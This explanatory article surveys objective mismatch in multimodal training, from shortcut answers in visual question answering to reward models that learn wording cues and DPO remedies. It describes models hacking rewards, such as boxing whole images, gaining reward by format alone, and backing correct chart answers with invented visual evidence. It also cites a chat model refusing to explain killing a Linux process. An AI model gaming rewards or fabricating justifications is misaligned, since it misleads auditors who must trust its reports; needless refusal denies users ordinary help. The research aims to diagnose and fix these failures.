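# Objective mismatch in multimodal training: how rewarded shortcuts and environment artifacts weaken grounding and robustness

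## What multimodal models are trained to do, and how score and ability come apart

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes in images, video or sound as well as text. Developers train these systems to raise a score, which may be based on correct answers, human preferences or completed tasks. The score is a proxy for an ability, such as reading a chart or carrying out an instruction with a robot arm. Sometimes the score rises while the ability stays the same or declines, which is called objective mismatch.

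*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that, after reinforcement learning, answered a question about a chart correctly and earned a high reward, but supported its answer with visual evidence that was not in the chart.

A correct answer alone does not show how the model reached it. The model may have read the right value and then described the chart badly, or it may have guessed. *V-Rubrics* (2026) argues more generally that a single score for the final answer cannot distinguish an accurate reading followed by a bad inference from a misreading followed by an answer that happens to be right. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (Sinha, Frunza and colleagues, 2026) lists errors that a correct answer and a fluent explanation can hide, including the wrong chart type, a value that the chart does not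 show, the wrong piece of evidence, and an arithmetic mistake. Such an answer is of little use to a bank or hospital that has to audit how its software reached a figure.

### From captions to rewards

The model in the chart case is a vision-language model, which takes text and images (or video) as input and produces text. Typically, an encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors, a small network converts these into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The visual part can stay fixed through later training. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, for example, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained only the language model in their main experiments, so a given picture produced the same vectors before and after training.

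Developers first train the model to predict the captions paired with images, using billions of pairs for large models. Supervised fine-tuning usually follows. The model gets an image, a question and a worked answer, and training makes each token of that answer more likely. This teaches the model to imitate its examples. Sinha and colleagues point out that a model can reproduce the style of the explanations in its examples and still misread the numbers it is explaining.

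Preference training uses comparisons instead of worked answers. A person or another model compares two responses to the same input and marks the better one, which makes the two a preference pair. Developers can use many such pairs to train a reward model, which assigns a single number to any response. If r₊ is the number for the preferred response and r₋ the number for the rejected one, the usual loss is log(1 + exp(r₋ − r₊)). The loss is about 0.13 when r₊ is two points higher than r₋ and about 2.13 when it is two points lower, so reducing the loss raises r₊ relative to r₋.

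Reinforcement learning then tunes the vision-language model, now called the policy, to write responses that the reward model scores highly. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) give the standard objective as expected reward minus β times a measure of how far the policy has drifted from its starting version. A large β keeps the policy close to that version. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains directly on the pairs, making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the reference.

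When a program can check the answer, developers can train on the program's scores instead of on preferences. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for it. In GRPO, the model writes several responses to one prompt, the program scores each, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely.

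Ye and colleagues drew five responses per prompt and gave half a point for a correct answer and half for stating exactly one answer in the required format. Suppose all five have the right format and two are correct. The rewards are 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.7. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, here about 0.245, which gives the correct responses +1.22 and the others −0.82. If all five had earned the same reward, every value would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

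Each value applies to every token of its response, including the explanation. If a correct response contains an invented description of the chart, training reinforces the description along with the answer. The program only compares the model's answer with a stored one and does not use the picture.

### Questions answered from their wording

This problem predates reinforcement learning on images. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) proposed the task of visual question answering, in which a model answers a free-form question about a picture. Its dataset held about 250,000 images and 760,000 questions, and researchers soon found that a model could do fairly well on it while making little use of the images.

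In *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016) took questions that occurred with at least 25 images and measured how often a model gave the same answer across images. For 56% of these questions, a simple model gave the same answer on at least half the images. Two newer models, which could give some image regions more weight than others, did so for 42% and 40%. Repetition did not hurt the score. The simple model reached 56% accuracy on questions where it repeated an answer on just over half the images, compared with 54% overall. The authors remarked that this behaviour is in a sense correct, because models are trained to capture the statistics of their dataset.

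These models lacked grounding, the dependence of an answer or action on what the image, sound or instruction contains. In a scene from Ye and colleagues, a plot shows eight labelled points, and the question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. That point is K8, at (−1, −1). If K8 moves to (6, −1) and nothing else changes, a grounded answer changes from −1 to 6.

*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) showed how answers not grounded in the image could still score points. "Tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" was correct for 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a", without reading the rest of the question or looking at the image, would have scored 87%. Such a rule is a shortcut, meaning that it scores points without using the intended evidence or skill and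 fails when conditions change.

The problem came partly from how people made the dataset. Annotators looked at the picture while writing their questions, so they asked whether there was a clock tower only when there was one. As a result, the correct answer to such questions was usually "yes". This pattern is an environment artifact, an accidental regularity in a dataset, simulator or task checker that predicts success there but not elsewhere.

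Goyal and colleagues responded by collecting a second image for each question. They showed workers the 24 images most similar to the original and asked them to pick one on which the same question had a different answer. A model that reads only the question must then get one image of the pair wrong. The winner of the 2016 VQA challenge, trained on the old data, scored 60.4% on the old test images and 54.2% on the rebalanced ones. Training on an equal amount of rebalanced data raised the latter score to 56.1%, and training on the full new set, about twice as large, raised it to 59.1%. The balancing was only partial, because workers found no suitable image for 22% of the questions and about 9% of the new images turned out to have the old answer. A model with no access to images still scored 43%.

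The rebalanced dataset, VQA v2, also kept the same answer frequencies in training and test, so memorising them still raised scores. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) re-sorted the data so that the frequencies differed and memorising them no longer helped. In one version, "white" was a common answer to "What color" questions in training, while "black" was the most frequent in the test. Every existing model they tried lost accuracy. The challenge winner's accuracy fell from 59.7% on the original VQA v2 split to 36.3% on the re-sorted one, and a popular attention-based model's fell from 52.0% to 25.0%.

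These are failures of robustness, the ability to maintain performance when irrelevant features of the input or setting change. Here, how often each answer occurred changed, while the kind of picture stayed the same. The models did not ignore the images entirely, since a question-only model scored 16.0% on the same test, about 20 points below the challenge winner. The winner used both the pictures and the answer frequencies, but its ordinary test score didn't show how much it relied on each.

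Newer models still have the problem. Ye and colleagues found that Google's Gemma-3 keeps about three quarters of its accuracy on free-form questions from an RLVR training corpus when the images are removed.

### What the reward pays for

The early models were trained to fit a fixed set of answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, and training favours those that score well, whatever the reason. The score is called a proxy reward because it stands in for what the developers want. Yao and colleagues tested a deliberately crude proxy, rewarding a chart-reading model for format alone. The reward rose 4.7-fold, while accuracy rose 1.1-fold.

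Score and ability can differ even when the reward takes the explanation into account. In *Chart-RL* (2026), a language model gives each response 1 point for a correct answer with reasoning that supports it, 0.5 for a correct answer with reasoning that does not, and 0 for a wrong answer, regardless of the reasoning. A lucky guess with an invented justification therefore scores higher than a careful reading of the chart that ends in an arithmetic error.

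Reward hacking means earning a higher proxy reward through behaviour that the reward was not meant to favour. For example, the survey by Wang and colleagues describes models that must draw a box around an object. Some learn to box the whole image or a single pixel, because the metric then counts more hits. The survey also mentions a stricter definition from Skalse and colleagues, under which hacking occurs only if performance on the true objective falls. The format experiment would not qualify if judged by accuracy, which rose slightly. The broader definition is probably more useful for multimodal models, because their accuracy often improves somewhat while their use of the image does not.

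### Three claims about a higher score

Ye and colleagues distinguish three claims about a model trained on images: its benchmark score rose, it uses the image at test time, and it learned from the images in training. A higher score alone does not establish either of the other two claims, and one of their experiments shows why the three should be kept separate.

They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on geometry problems with diagrams, and trained a second copy on the same problems with a plain gray canvas in place of every diagram. When they tested both with the real diagrams, training with diagrams had raised accuracy by 23.8 points from the starting model's 17.5%, and training on gray canvases had raised it by 12.5 points. When they tested with gray canvases instead, the gains shrank to 1.9 and 1.4 points. The model trained on gray canvases therefore needed real diagrams at test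 to show most of its improvement, although its training on these problems had included none.

Training can strengthen ways of answering that don't depend on vision, and a model can later combine these with information from an image. *SeePhys Pro* (2026) reports that image-free training improved results on other mathematics and science benchmarks. It traces the gains mainly to the text, because they shrank as the experimenters deleted more of each question's wording from training.

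The usual check, removing the image at test time, therefore shows only whether correct answers depend on the image. Finding out whether the model learned anything from the images during training requires a matched training run without them.

### Where the phrase comes from

The term "objective mismatch" began in model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions and then plans with those predictions. Lambert, Amos and colleagues observed in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that prediction and control have different objectives. Training makes the predictor assign high probability to the observed next state, while the controller picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Researchers hoped that better prediction would lead to better control.

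The authors trained 1,000 predictors for cartpole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart. Better prediction tended to go with higher reward on data from an expert controller, but they found no clear relation on data from the whole range of possible states. They then deliberately broke the link by adjusting only the last layer of one predictor, about 1% of its parameters. Its reward fell from 176 to 98, while its predictions on the validation data got slightly better. A few years later, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveyed and classified the remedies that had been proposed.

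*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) extended the term "objective mismatch" to training on human feedback, where the reward model, the policy and the final evaluation can all become misaligned with one another. Developers tend to assume that a rising reward means an improving model, but the reward model's agreement with held-out human choices usually reaches only 60 to 75%. In one of the paper's examples, a chat version of Llama 2, Meta's language model, refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, as though the request concerned a living thing. DPO reduces the mismatch between reward and policy by tying them together, but the evaluation remains separate.

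Multimodal training inherits these problems and adds one that is harder to notice. In cartpole, a drop in reward exposed the bad predictor, and anyone who reads the Linux refusal can tell that it is silly. With a chart or a geometry problem, a model can get the correct answer from the wording of the question instead of from the picture. The reward for that answer is accurate, and the benchmark will usually agree with it because it checks the same kind of answer in much the same way. The mismatch is in how the model reached the answer, so a more accurate answer key would not detect it.

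## Why training settles on the shortcut

How much a model gains by using the image depends on how well it could score without it. Take a question q that occurs with many different pictures, and let P(y | q) be the share of those pictures for which y is the correct answer. A model that reads only the question can do no better than give the most common answer every time. Its score on that question is then the largest of the shares, and mixing in other answers would only lower it. The average over questions is the best score reachable without the image:

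B = average over q of [ max over y of P(y | q) ]

In the first visual question answering dataset, B was at least 0.87 for questions beginning "Do you see a" and at least 0.41 for those beginning "What sport is". These are lower limits because the rest of each question can contain more clues to the answer.

Suppose a model that uses the picture answers correctly with probability a. If a correct answer earns one point, using the picture earns a on average and guessing earns B, so a reward for correctness favours using the picture only where a is greater than B. This can vary by type of question. For example, training may teach a model to read charts, where guesses rarely succeed, while it still answers "yes" to questions that begin "Do you see a".

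### A hundred bananas

Suppose a model is trained on 100 photographs of bananas, 80 yellow and 20 green, and is always asked what colour the banana is. When it uses the image, it reads the colour correctly 70% of the time. Always answering "yellow" earns an average of 0.80 per photograph and using the image earns 0.70, so the reward favours the guess. But the guess is wrong for all 20 green bananas, whereas using the image gets about 14 of them right. If half the bananas in a later batch are green, the guess is right only 50% of the time, and using the image still gives 70% accuracy.

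The example assumes that the model reads both colours equally well, cannot tell its correct readings from its incorrect ones, and does not get better at reading. It also assumes that the model either guesses or looks, though it could combine the two by answering "green" only when it reads green. With two colours this doesn't help. The model would read 24 of the yellow bananas and 14 of the green ones as green, so "yellow" is more likely to be correct even after a green reading. Reading does better than always guessing "yellow" only when it is more than 80% accurate.

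The result can change with more colours. If misreadings of a yellow banana fall evenly on three other colours, the model misreads only 8 of the 80 yellow bananas as green. If it answers "green" when it reads green and "yellow" otherwise, it earns 72 + 14 = 86 points. This beats the guess, even though the model still reads colour correctly only 70% of the time. Comparing a with B therefore shows which of two pure strategies earns more, but does not rule out a mixed strategy that uses the image a little, as the 2016 challenge winner seems to have done.

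B is also hard to measure. It has to refer to new pictures from the same source, because in a training set where every question occurs only once, a model could memorise all the answers and score 100% without any pictures. Researchers can measure how well a particular model does without the pictures. Before training, Ye and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question with the image removed and called the average success rate the blind reward opportunity. It was 0.003 for a 7-billion-parameter model on their own coordinate plots. But on similar plots with eight points, a smaller untrained model got 8% right with a blank canvas by repeating a fixed coordinate. A low blind score can therefore mean that the model has not found the best guess yet.

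### What a group of answers can teach

Group-based reinforcement learning makes it harder still for a weak visual skill to catch up. In GRPO, correctness provides a signal only when a group contains both right and wrong answers. If each of G answers is right with probability p, all of them are right with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

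1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

For groups of G = 5 answers, the chance of a mixed group, with both correct and incorrect answers, is 0.91 at p = 0.6 and 0.23 at p = 0.05. A guess that works 60% of the time therefore produces about four times as many informative groups as a visual skill that succeeds 5% of the time. A single correct answer among five does receive a larger value (+2) than each of three correct answers (+0.82), but the totals for correct answers in the two groups are similar (2 and 2.45). Larger groups narrow the gap in how often groups are informative, since with 16 answers the chance of a mixed group at p = 0.05 rises to 0.56.

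The formula assumes independent answers from the same version of the model, all with the same chance p of being right. p is specific to each prompt and can be very different from the model's average score. A model that always answers "yellow" averages 0.80 on the bananas, but p is 1 for every yellow banana and 0 for every green one. None of its groups contains both right and wrong answers, so the correctness reward provides no further training signal.

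Before it reaches that point, the mixed groups can push it further toward the guess. Suppose that for each of the 100 photographs, four answers are "yellow" and one comes from looking:

| Photograph | What the model sees | Number of groups | Effect on looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow banana | Yellow | 56 | None, all five answers are right |
| Yellow banana | Green | 24 | Discouraged (−2), the only wrong answer |
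| Green banana | Green | 14 | Encouraged (+2), the only right answer |
| Green banana | Yellow | 6 | None, all five answers are wrong |

If these updates carry over from one photograph to another, the model becomes less likely to look at the image, because 24 groups favor the shortcut and 14 favor looking. As looking becomes rarer, fewer groups contain an answer based on it, so it is less likely to recover.

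In real training, p varies from prompt to prompt. Ye and colleagues recorded the groups from the first step of training on their coordinate plots. In one run, the model was right 22% of the time on questions that required finding a point. If every prompt had been equally hard, 72% of the groups would have contained both right and wrong answers. Only 63% did, because very easy and very hard prompts seldom produce both.

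Across three runs, 58 to 67% of these groups had both right and wrong answers, but 80 to 84% had some difference in reward, because half of each reward was for format. Early in training, a model can therefore receive many updates that have nothing to do with whether its answers are right. This does not last, because models soon master the format.

### Inputs that are learned faster

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that has already learned to favour some inputs over others. Ordinary supervised training can produce this preference because updates shrink as the error shrinks. With cross-entropy loss, the size of the gradient on the correct answer's score is one minus the probability the model gives that answer. If the wording alone has raised that probability to 0.98, the gradient is 0.02, compared with 0.5 when the probability is 0.5, so the example does little to teach the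 model to use the picture.

In 2020, Wang and colleagues (not the group behind the 2026 survey of reward hacking) found that networks trained on video frames and sound recognised human actions less well than networks trained on the frames alone. This was puzzling because the extra input should have helped or, at worst, made no difference.

Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, proposed the greedy learner hypothesis, which holds that a network comes to rely on whichever input it can learn from fastest and then stops learning from the others. To test it, they built networks with one branch per input and connections that passed information between the branches. They cut those connections and measured how much accuracy each branch lost.

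One network recognised hand gestures from ordinary colour video and depth video, which records how far away each point is. It had learned to rely almost entirely on depth. The colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without information from the depth video, while the depth branch lost only 1% without the colour video.

For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained networks on two copies of the same input. The imbalance was as likely to favour one copy as the other and averaged about zero over many runs. With two different inputs, it averaged about 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 on three datasets, on a scale where 1 means complete reliance on one input. A measure of how fast the network learned from each input showed a similar pattern.

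One experiment used handwritten digits, each shown as a grey image and a coloured one. The colour nearly always matched the digit in training but mostly did not in the test. A network given only the grey images reached 99% accuracy, while a network given both reached 45%. Speeding up learning from the neglected input raised this to 91%, which is good evidence that the imbalance in learning caused much of the failure. But this dataset was built to contain a misleading cue. On the gesture videos and a set of 3D objects, the network with both inputs did slightly better than the best single-input network, even though it used them unevenly.

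A network trained on two inputs together does not always favor the easier one. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, proved for a simple network that joint training can leave one input mostly unlearned. In their proof, the network learns the input that better fits its random starting weights. *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning* (2023) similarly proved, in its own simplified setting, that joint training learns fewer features from each input than separate training does.

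An input can also be quick to learn without being very useful. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) gives a small example in which the network first learns to use the input that reduces the error less. The model then relies on that input and performs worse overall than it could.

Timing also seems to matter. *Adaptive Unimodal Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Acquisition* (2025) reports that balancing the inputs early in training improved the final model considerably, and cites earlier evidence that longer training does not recover information missed at the start. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) found in experiments that networks learned much faster from sound than from images, so sound could dominate once joint training began.

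Most of these networks were small classifiers, and Huang and colleagues left pretrained encoders out of their theory. Vision-language models usually start from a language model trained on a great deal of text, which gives text a long head start over images. The closest test is *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), by researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford, who varied when images were introduced during pretraining. When images came late, the visual parts of the model learned less and the model relied more on what it knew from language. The researchers call this "vision laziness".

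In the same work, the harm came from adding the images late, not from strong language ability itself. Adding more text while holding the amount of visual data fixed improved every category of visual understanding that the researchers tested.

One input can also dominate in finished models, and it need not be text. *Physics-based phenomenological characterization of cross-modal bias in multimodal models* (2026) tested a Qwen2.5 model and Google's Gemma 3n on faces, voices and both together. With both, the models made much the same errors as with faces alone. For example, when Gemma 3n misjudged a voice alone, it tended strongly to answer "neutral", but this tendency almost vanished when the face was added. The experiment shows which input dominated the answers, but not whether the models had learned that input faster.

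*The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that text is often easier to learn from than images because a pattern in a short text is quick to pick up, while a picture contains much fine detail. This may be why reward models learn text-only cues in preference data.

### Matching images to captions

Many vision-language models get their image encoder from a different kind of training, in which the task is to match pictures with their captions. The model receives a batch of images and captions and gives each possible pairing a similarity score. If s₊ is an image's score with its own caption and s₁, s₂ and so on are its scores with all the captions in the batch, including its own, the loss for that image is

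−log [ exp(s₊) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …) ]

The loss approaches zero once the right caption scores far above the rest, whichever feature the model used to separate them. If only one picture in the batch has a boat, the model can match it to its caption by detecting the boat, and training does little to make the model also encode the red car beside it.

In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) tested this by adding an artificial cue to two standard datasets. They gave each image its own number, drew it across the top of the image and added it to the end of its captions. The original content was still there, but a model could now match images to captions by reading the numbers.

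The experiment used CLIP, a large pretrained model that was trained further, and VSE++, a smaller model trained from scratch. When the test images and captions also carried numbers, both models matched them perfectly. The table gives their scores on tests without numbers. Each score is the sum of six percentages, so the maximum is 600. The percentages measure how often the right match came first, in the top five or in the top ten, when searching from images to captions and from captions to images.

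| Model and dataset | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers | Trained with numbers and an added caption task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 | 463.6 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 | 223.4 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 | 274.6 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 | 71.3 |

VSE++ had learned almost nothing except the numbers. CLIP performed worse than it had before this extra training, so it had lost some of its ability to match pictures by their content.

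Damage to the images does not by itself explain the lower scores. When Bleeker and colleagues added numbers to only the images or only the captions, so that the numbers were useless for matching, CLIP's scores did not fall and those of VSE++ fell slightly at most. Giving every pair the same number did not hurt CLIP either. Scores fell further as the numbers distinguished more of the pairs in a batch.

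The added task in the last column required the model to reconstruct the meaning of each caption, which it could not do from a number alone. The task helped in all four cases but never restored the original score. A second remedy, which altered the features the model was relying on, helped CLIP but had no effect on VSE++.

Ordinary captions do not contain serial numbers, so the experiment does not measure how common such shortcuts are in real data. It does show that a model can satisfy this loss using a cue unrelated to the scene, and may then fail to learn other features or even lose those it had already learned. If developers later keep the image encoder fixed, the language model can use only the image information that the encoder kept.

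### Speed and lost skills

B and the mixed-group formula help predict which behaviour training will favour, but not how quickly a shortcut will form. The speed also depends on the model's starting abilities, the learning rate and how often the model tries something else. B is a property of the data, so it is the same for large and small models, but they can learn at very different speeds. On Ye and colleagues' eight-point plots, a 3-billion-parameter model needed 30 steps to reach the accuracy that the 7-billion-parameter model reached in 10, partly because it started from a lower accuracy.

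They also do not predict whether a model will lose a skill it no longer needs to earn the reward. Ye and colleagues trained both models on geometry problems with real diagrams. After a long run with the image encoder also trainable, the smaller model got worse at locating named points in plots. The larger model improved slightly after a shorter run.

The same uncertainty applies to the bananas. A model that always answers "yellow" earns 0.80 whether it can still read colour correctly 70% of the time or has lost that ability altogether.

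## Preference training that ignores the image

A reward model can often distinguish a preferred answer from a rejected one by the wording alone, even when both answers describe a picture. To measure the extent of this, Li and colleagues turned InternVL2-8B, an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model, into a reward model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. They kept the image encoder fixed and trained the rest on preference pairs.

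For an image v, a question q, a preferred answer a₊ and a rejected answer a₋, the reward-model loss from the first section becomes

−log σ( r(v, q, a₊) − r(v, q, a₋) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

It comes from the 1952 Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores.

The image v appears in both terms, but r can stay the same when v changes. Suppose r depends only on the question and the answer, and that the wording of a pair points to the preferred answer with probability p. The lowest average loss such a model can reach is

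−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

A model that ignores the image minimizes its average preference loss by scoring the likelier answer higher by log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that this answer is preferred given the text alone. At p = 0.5 the loss is 0.69, the same as if both answers were scored equally. It falls to 0.33 at p = 0.9 and 0.06 at p = 0.99, where using the image could reduce it very little further.

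Ordinary preference datasets make a high p likely because each pair of answers is about one picture and does not appear again with a second picture that reverses the preference. Goyal and colleagues added such reversals to visual question answering. Without them, a rule based on wording alone can rank every training pair correctly.

### High accuracy that does not transfer

Li and colleagues used three datasets with different kinds of labels. For VLFeedback, OpenAI's GPT-4V rated four answers to each of about 80,000 instructions. POVID's rejected answers are standard answers with hallucinations, or false details, added. For RLHF-V, people corrected the errors in models' answers. The table shows how often each reward model matched the labels on new pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

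| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

Average accuracy was 91.4% when training and test pairs came from the same dataset, and 68.1% when the test pairs came from a different source (out-of-distribution). The model trained on POVID had perfect accuracy on POVID but did slightly worse than guessing on RLHF-V.

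Dataset size explains little of the difference in out-of-distribution accuracy. Cutting VLFeedback from 79,000 training instructions to 3,000 lowered its average accuracy only from 79.3% to 78.8%, while POVID, with 16,000 instructions, reached 53.9%.

The researchers then removed the images from both training and test, and accuracy on the model's own dataset fell by an average of only 1.2 points. On RLHF-V it fell from 87.0% to 85.5%, a difference of six pairs out of 400. When they removed the images only from the test, accuracy fell by 2.8 points, so the reward models had probably learned to use the images a little. Part of that drop may come from testing the models on a kind of input that was not in their training data.

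High accuracy without images shows that wording is enough within a dataset. It does not explain the failures on other datasets, since GPT-4V and human correctors may simply prefer different things. To connect the two, Li and colleagues trained a text-only copy of each reward model, with the same starting weights and the same pairs but no images. They used this copy to split each out-of-distribution test set, and defined Shortcut-Failure Degradation (SFD) for the ordinary reward model as

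SFD = accuracy on pairs the text-only copy gets right − accuracy on pairs it gets wrong

For example, suppose the text-only copy is right on 600 of 1,000 pairs. If the ordinary model gets 85% of those right and 45% of the other 400, its overall accuracy is 69% and its SFD is 40 points (85 − 45). Measured SFD values ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5.

Some of that gap would probably appear even if the reward model used images well. Some pairs are hard for any model because their two answers are about equally good, and models with the same starting weights and training pairs tend to share mistakes. Comparing two image-based reward models trained with different random seeds would measure this baseline. Still, 39.5 points is a large gap, and it is consistent with how little accuracy the models lost without images.

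### Length and stray details

The reward model trained on RLHF-V must have learned more than the obvious shortcut of preferring longer answers. Always picking the longer answer would be correct on 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback pairs and only 31.5% of POVID pairs, but the model got 75.0% on POVID.

Li and colleagues tested whether answer length explained their text-only models' accuracy by dropping test pairs until the preferred and rejected answers were equally long overall. The models lost only a little accuracy. Balancing length still leaves every other difference in wording in place.

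In POVID, one such difference comes from how its makers added the hallucinations. If the standard answer to a question about how many people are at a table is "Three people are sitting at the table," the altered version might be "Four people are sitting at the table, next to a tall vase of red flowers." Only the number matters to the question, but the vase is an easier sign of a rejected answer. Such irrelevant description is an environment artifact in the preference dataset, and a reward model can learn to penalize it without counting people. When the researchers slightly reworded one pair of answers to break the pattern, neither the text-only model nor the one with images scored the right answer higher. This was a single constructed case, so it doesn't show how often the pattern decides a score.

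Larger models did not fix the problem. Versions with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters all did poorly when trained on POVID and tested on RLHF-V. Cutting each image into more pieces to give the model finer detail helped somewhat on new datasets, but SFD barely changed between 6 and 12 pieces.

### Reweighting with a text-only model

Removing every telltale phrase by hand is hopeless, because nobody knows them all. Li and colleagues instead used the text-only model to find the pairs on which wording fails. They trained it alongside the main reward model and gave each pair the weight

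w = Lₜ / (L + Lₜ)

where L is the main model's loss on the pair and Lₜ is the text-only model's loss. The main model then minimises w × L. If the text-only loss is 2.0 and the main loss is 0.5, the weight is 0.8. If the text-only loss is 0.05, the weight drops to 0.09. The algorithm treats w as a constant when it computes each update, so the main model cannot lower its loss by manipulating the weight. After training, developers discard the text-only model, and the reward model costs no more to run than before.

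Average out-of-distribution accuracy rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the training distribution fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. SFD fell in all six transfers. Out-of-distribution accuracy gains were 6.4, 6.8 and 10.4 points for the models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

The method's weighting is crude. In the paper's theoretical approximation, which assumes that both models have finished learning, w is 1 for a pair whose label depends entirely on the image and falls only to 0.5 for a pair whose label can be determined from the wording alone. It drops below 0.5 only while the main model lags behind the text-only one. The text-only model also fails on mislabelled pairs, so the weight on such a pair rises if the main model starts to memorise the wrong label. Training also needs a second reward model of the same size. Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data still differs by about 12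 points, though some of that gap may reflect real disagreement between the datasets about what makes a good answer.

### Direct preference optimization without the image

DPO has no separate reward model, but its loss has the same form. Let π be the model in training and π₀ the starting model. The implicit reward of an answer a is

s(a) = β log [ π(a | v, q) / π₀(a | v, q) ]

and the loss is −log σ( s(a₊) − s(a₋) ), where β again limits drift from the starting model.

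This loss can fall without any new use of the image. Suppose training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that depends only on the question and the answer, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Dividing by π₀ removes the image's effect on the starting model's probabilities. The rescaling is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the difference, and the loss depends only on the factors for the two answers.

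The resulting model still uses the image through π₀, but a strong preference for certain wording can override that information. Suppose a picture has no clock tower, and the starting model gives "no" four times the probability of "yes". If the preference pairs favour "yes", training might shift the log-odds by 2 in that direction for every picture. With β = 0.1, this shift only lowers the loss on such a pair from 0.69 to 0.60, but it raises the probability of "yes" for the picture without a tower from 20% to about 65%.

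In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO was learning from images at all. They trained one copy of Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 preference pairs and another on the same pairs with the images removed. On MMHalBench, where GPT-4 grades answers about pictures from 0 to 6 and flags hallucinations, the copy trained without images did about as well or slightly better.

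The experiment tested one small model on one benchmark. Ordinary DPO had raised the model's score only from 2.11 to 2.28, so the images could not have contributed much to the improvement. This is good evidence that this DPO run gained little from its images, but weak evidence about preference training that works well.

### Comparing images instead of answers

Wang and colleagues added two terms to the loss, and called the resulting method mDPO. The image-comparison term keeps the question and the preferred answer fixed and changes the picture:

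−log σ( β log [ π(a₊ | v, q) / π₀(a₊ | v, q) ] − β log [ π(a₊ | v′, q) / π₀(a₊ | v′, q) ] )

Here v is the original image and v′ is a random crop of less than 20% of it. This term stays at 0.69 if training makes the answer more likely by the same factor with both images. It falls only if the answer's probability with the full image rises relative to its probability with the crop.

The anchoring term addresses a separate flaw in DPO, which compares answers only with each other. Suppose the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 10 and the rejected answer's falls by 30. With β = 0.1, the DPO loss is only 0.13, although the preferred answer is now about 22,000 times less likely than before. The anchoring term is −log σ( s(a₊) − δ ), with δ = 0 by default. In this example, it equals 1.31, which pushes the preferred answer's probability back up.

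The table compares the methods on MMHalBench and on AMBER, a benchmark in which models describe images. Coverage is the share of an image's objects that appear in the description.

| Model | Training | MMHalBench score | MMHalBench answers with hallucinations | AMBER answers with hallucinations | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny 3B | None added | 2.11 | 58% | 64.9% | 75.6% |
| Bunny 3B | DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 58.9% | 74.1% |
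| Bunny 3B | mDPO | 2.96 | 42% | 37.7% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | None added | 2.19 | 57% | 34.7% | 51.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | DPO | 2.14 | 65% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | mDPO | 2.39 | 54% | 24.5% | 52.4% |

Bunny's descriptions covered fewer objects after mDPO, which may partly explain why its hallucinations fell. That explanation does not work for LLaVA, whose coverage rose slightly while its hallucinations fell by about ten points.

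The image-comparison term has a possible shortcut of its own. A crop may look different from a normal photograph, and a model could learn to lower the probability of any detailed answer when it sees one, without checking the details. Later methods therefore use more varied images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, describe several. CHiP adds finer-grained comparisons of the text alongside the comparison of images, S-VCO uses counterfactual images, and Re-Align retrieves its contrasting images from a collection. Their own method, MISP-DPO, compares the right picture with three wrong ones at once. If dᵢ is the implicit reward of the preferred answer with wrong picture i minus its reward with the right one, the image loss is

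log(1 + e^(d₁) + e^(d₂) + e^(d₃))

The three pictures come from a large photo collection. A selection algorithm favours pictures that differ from the original in several ways, such as objects, colours or layout, so that no single visual cue is enough to reject them all.

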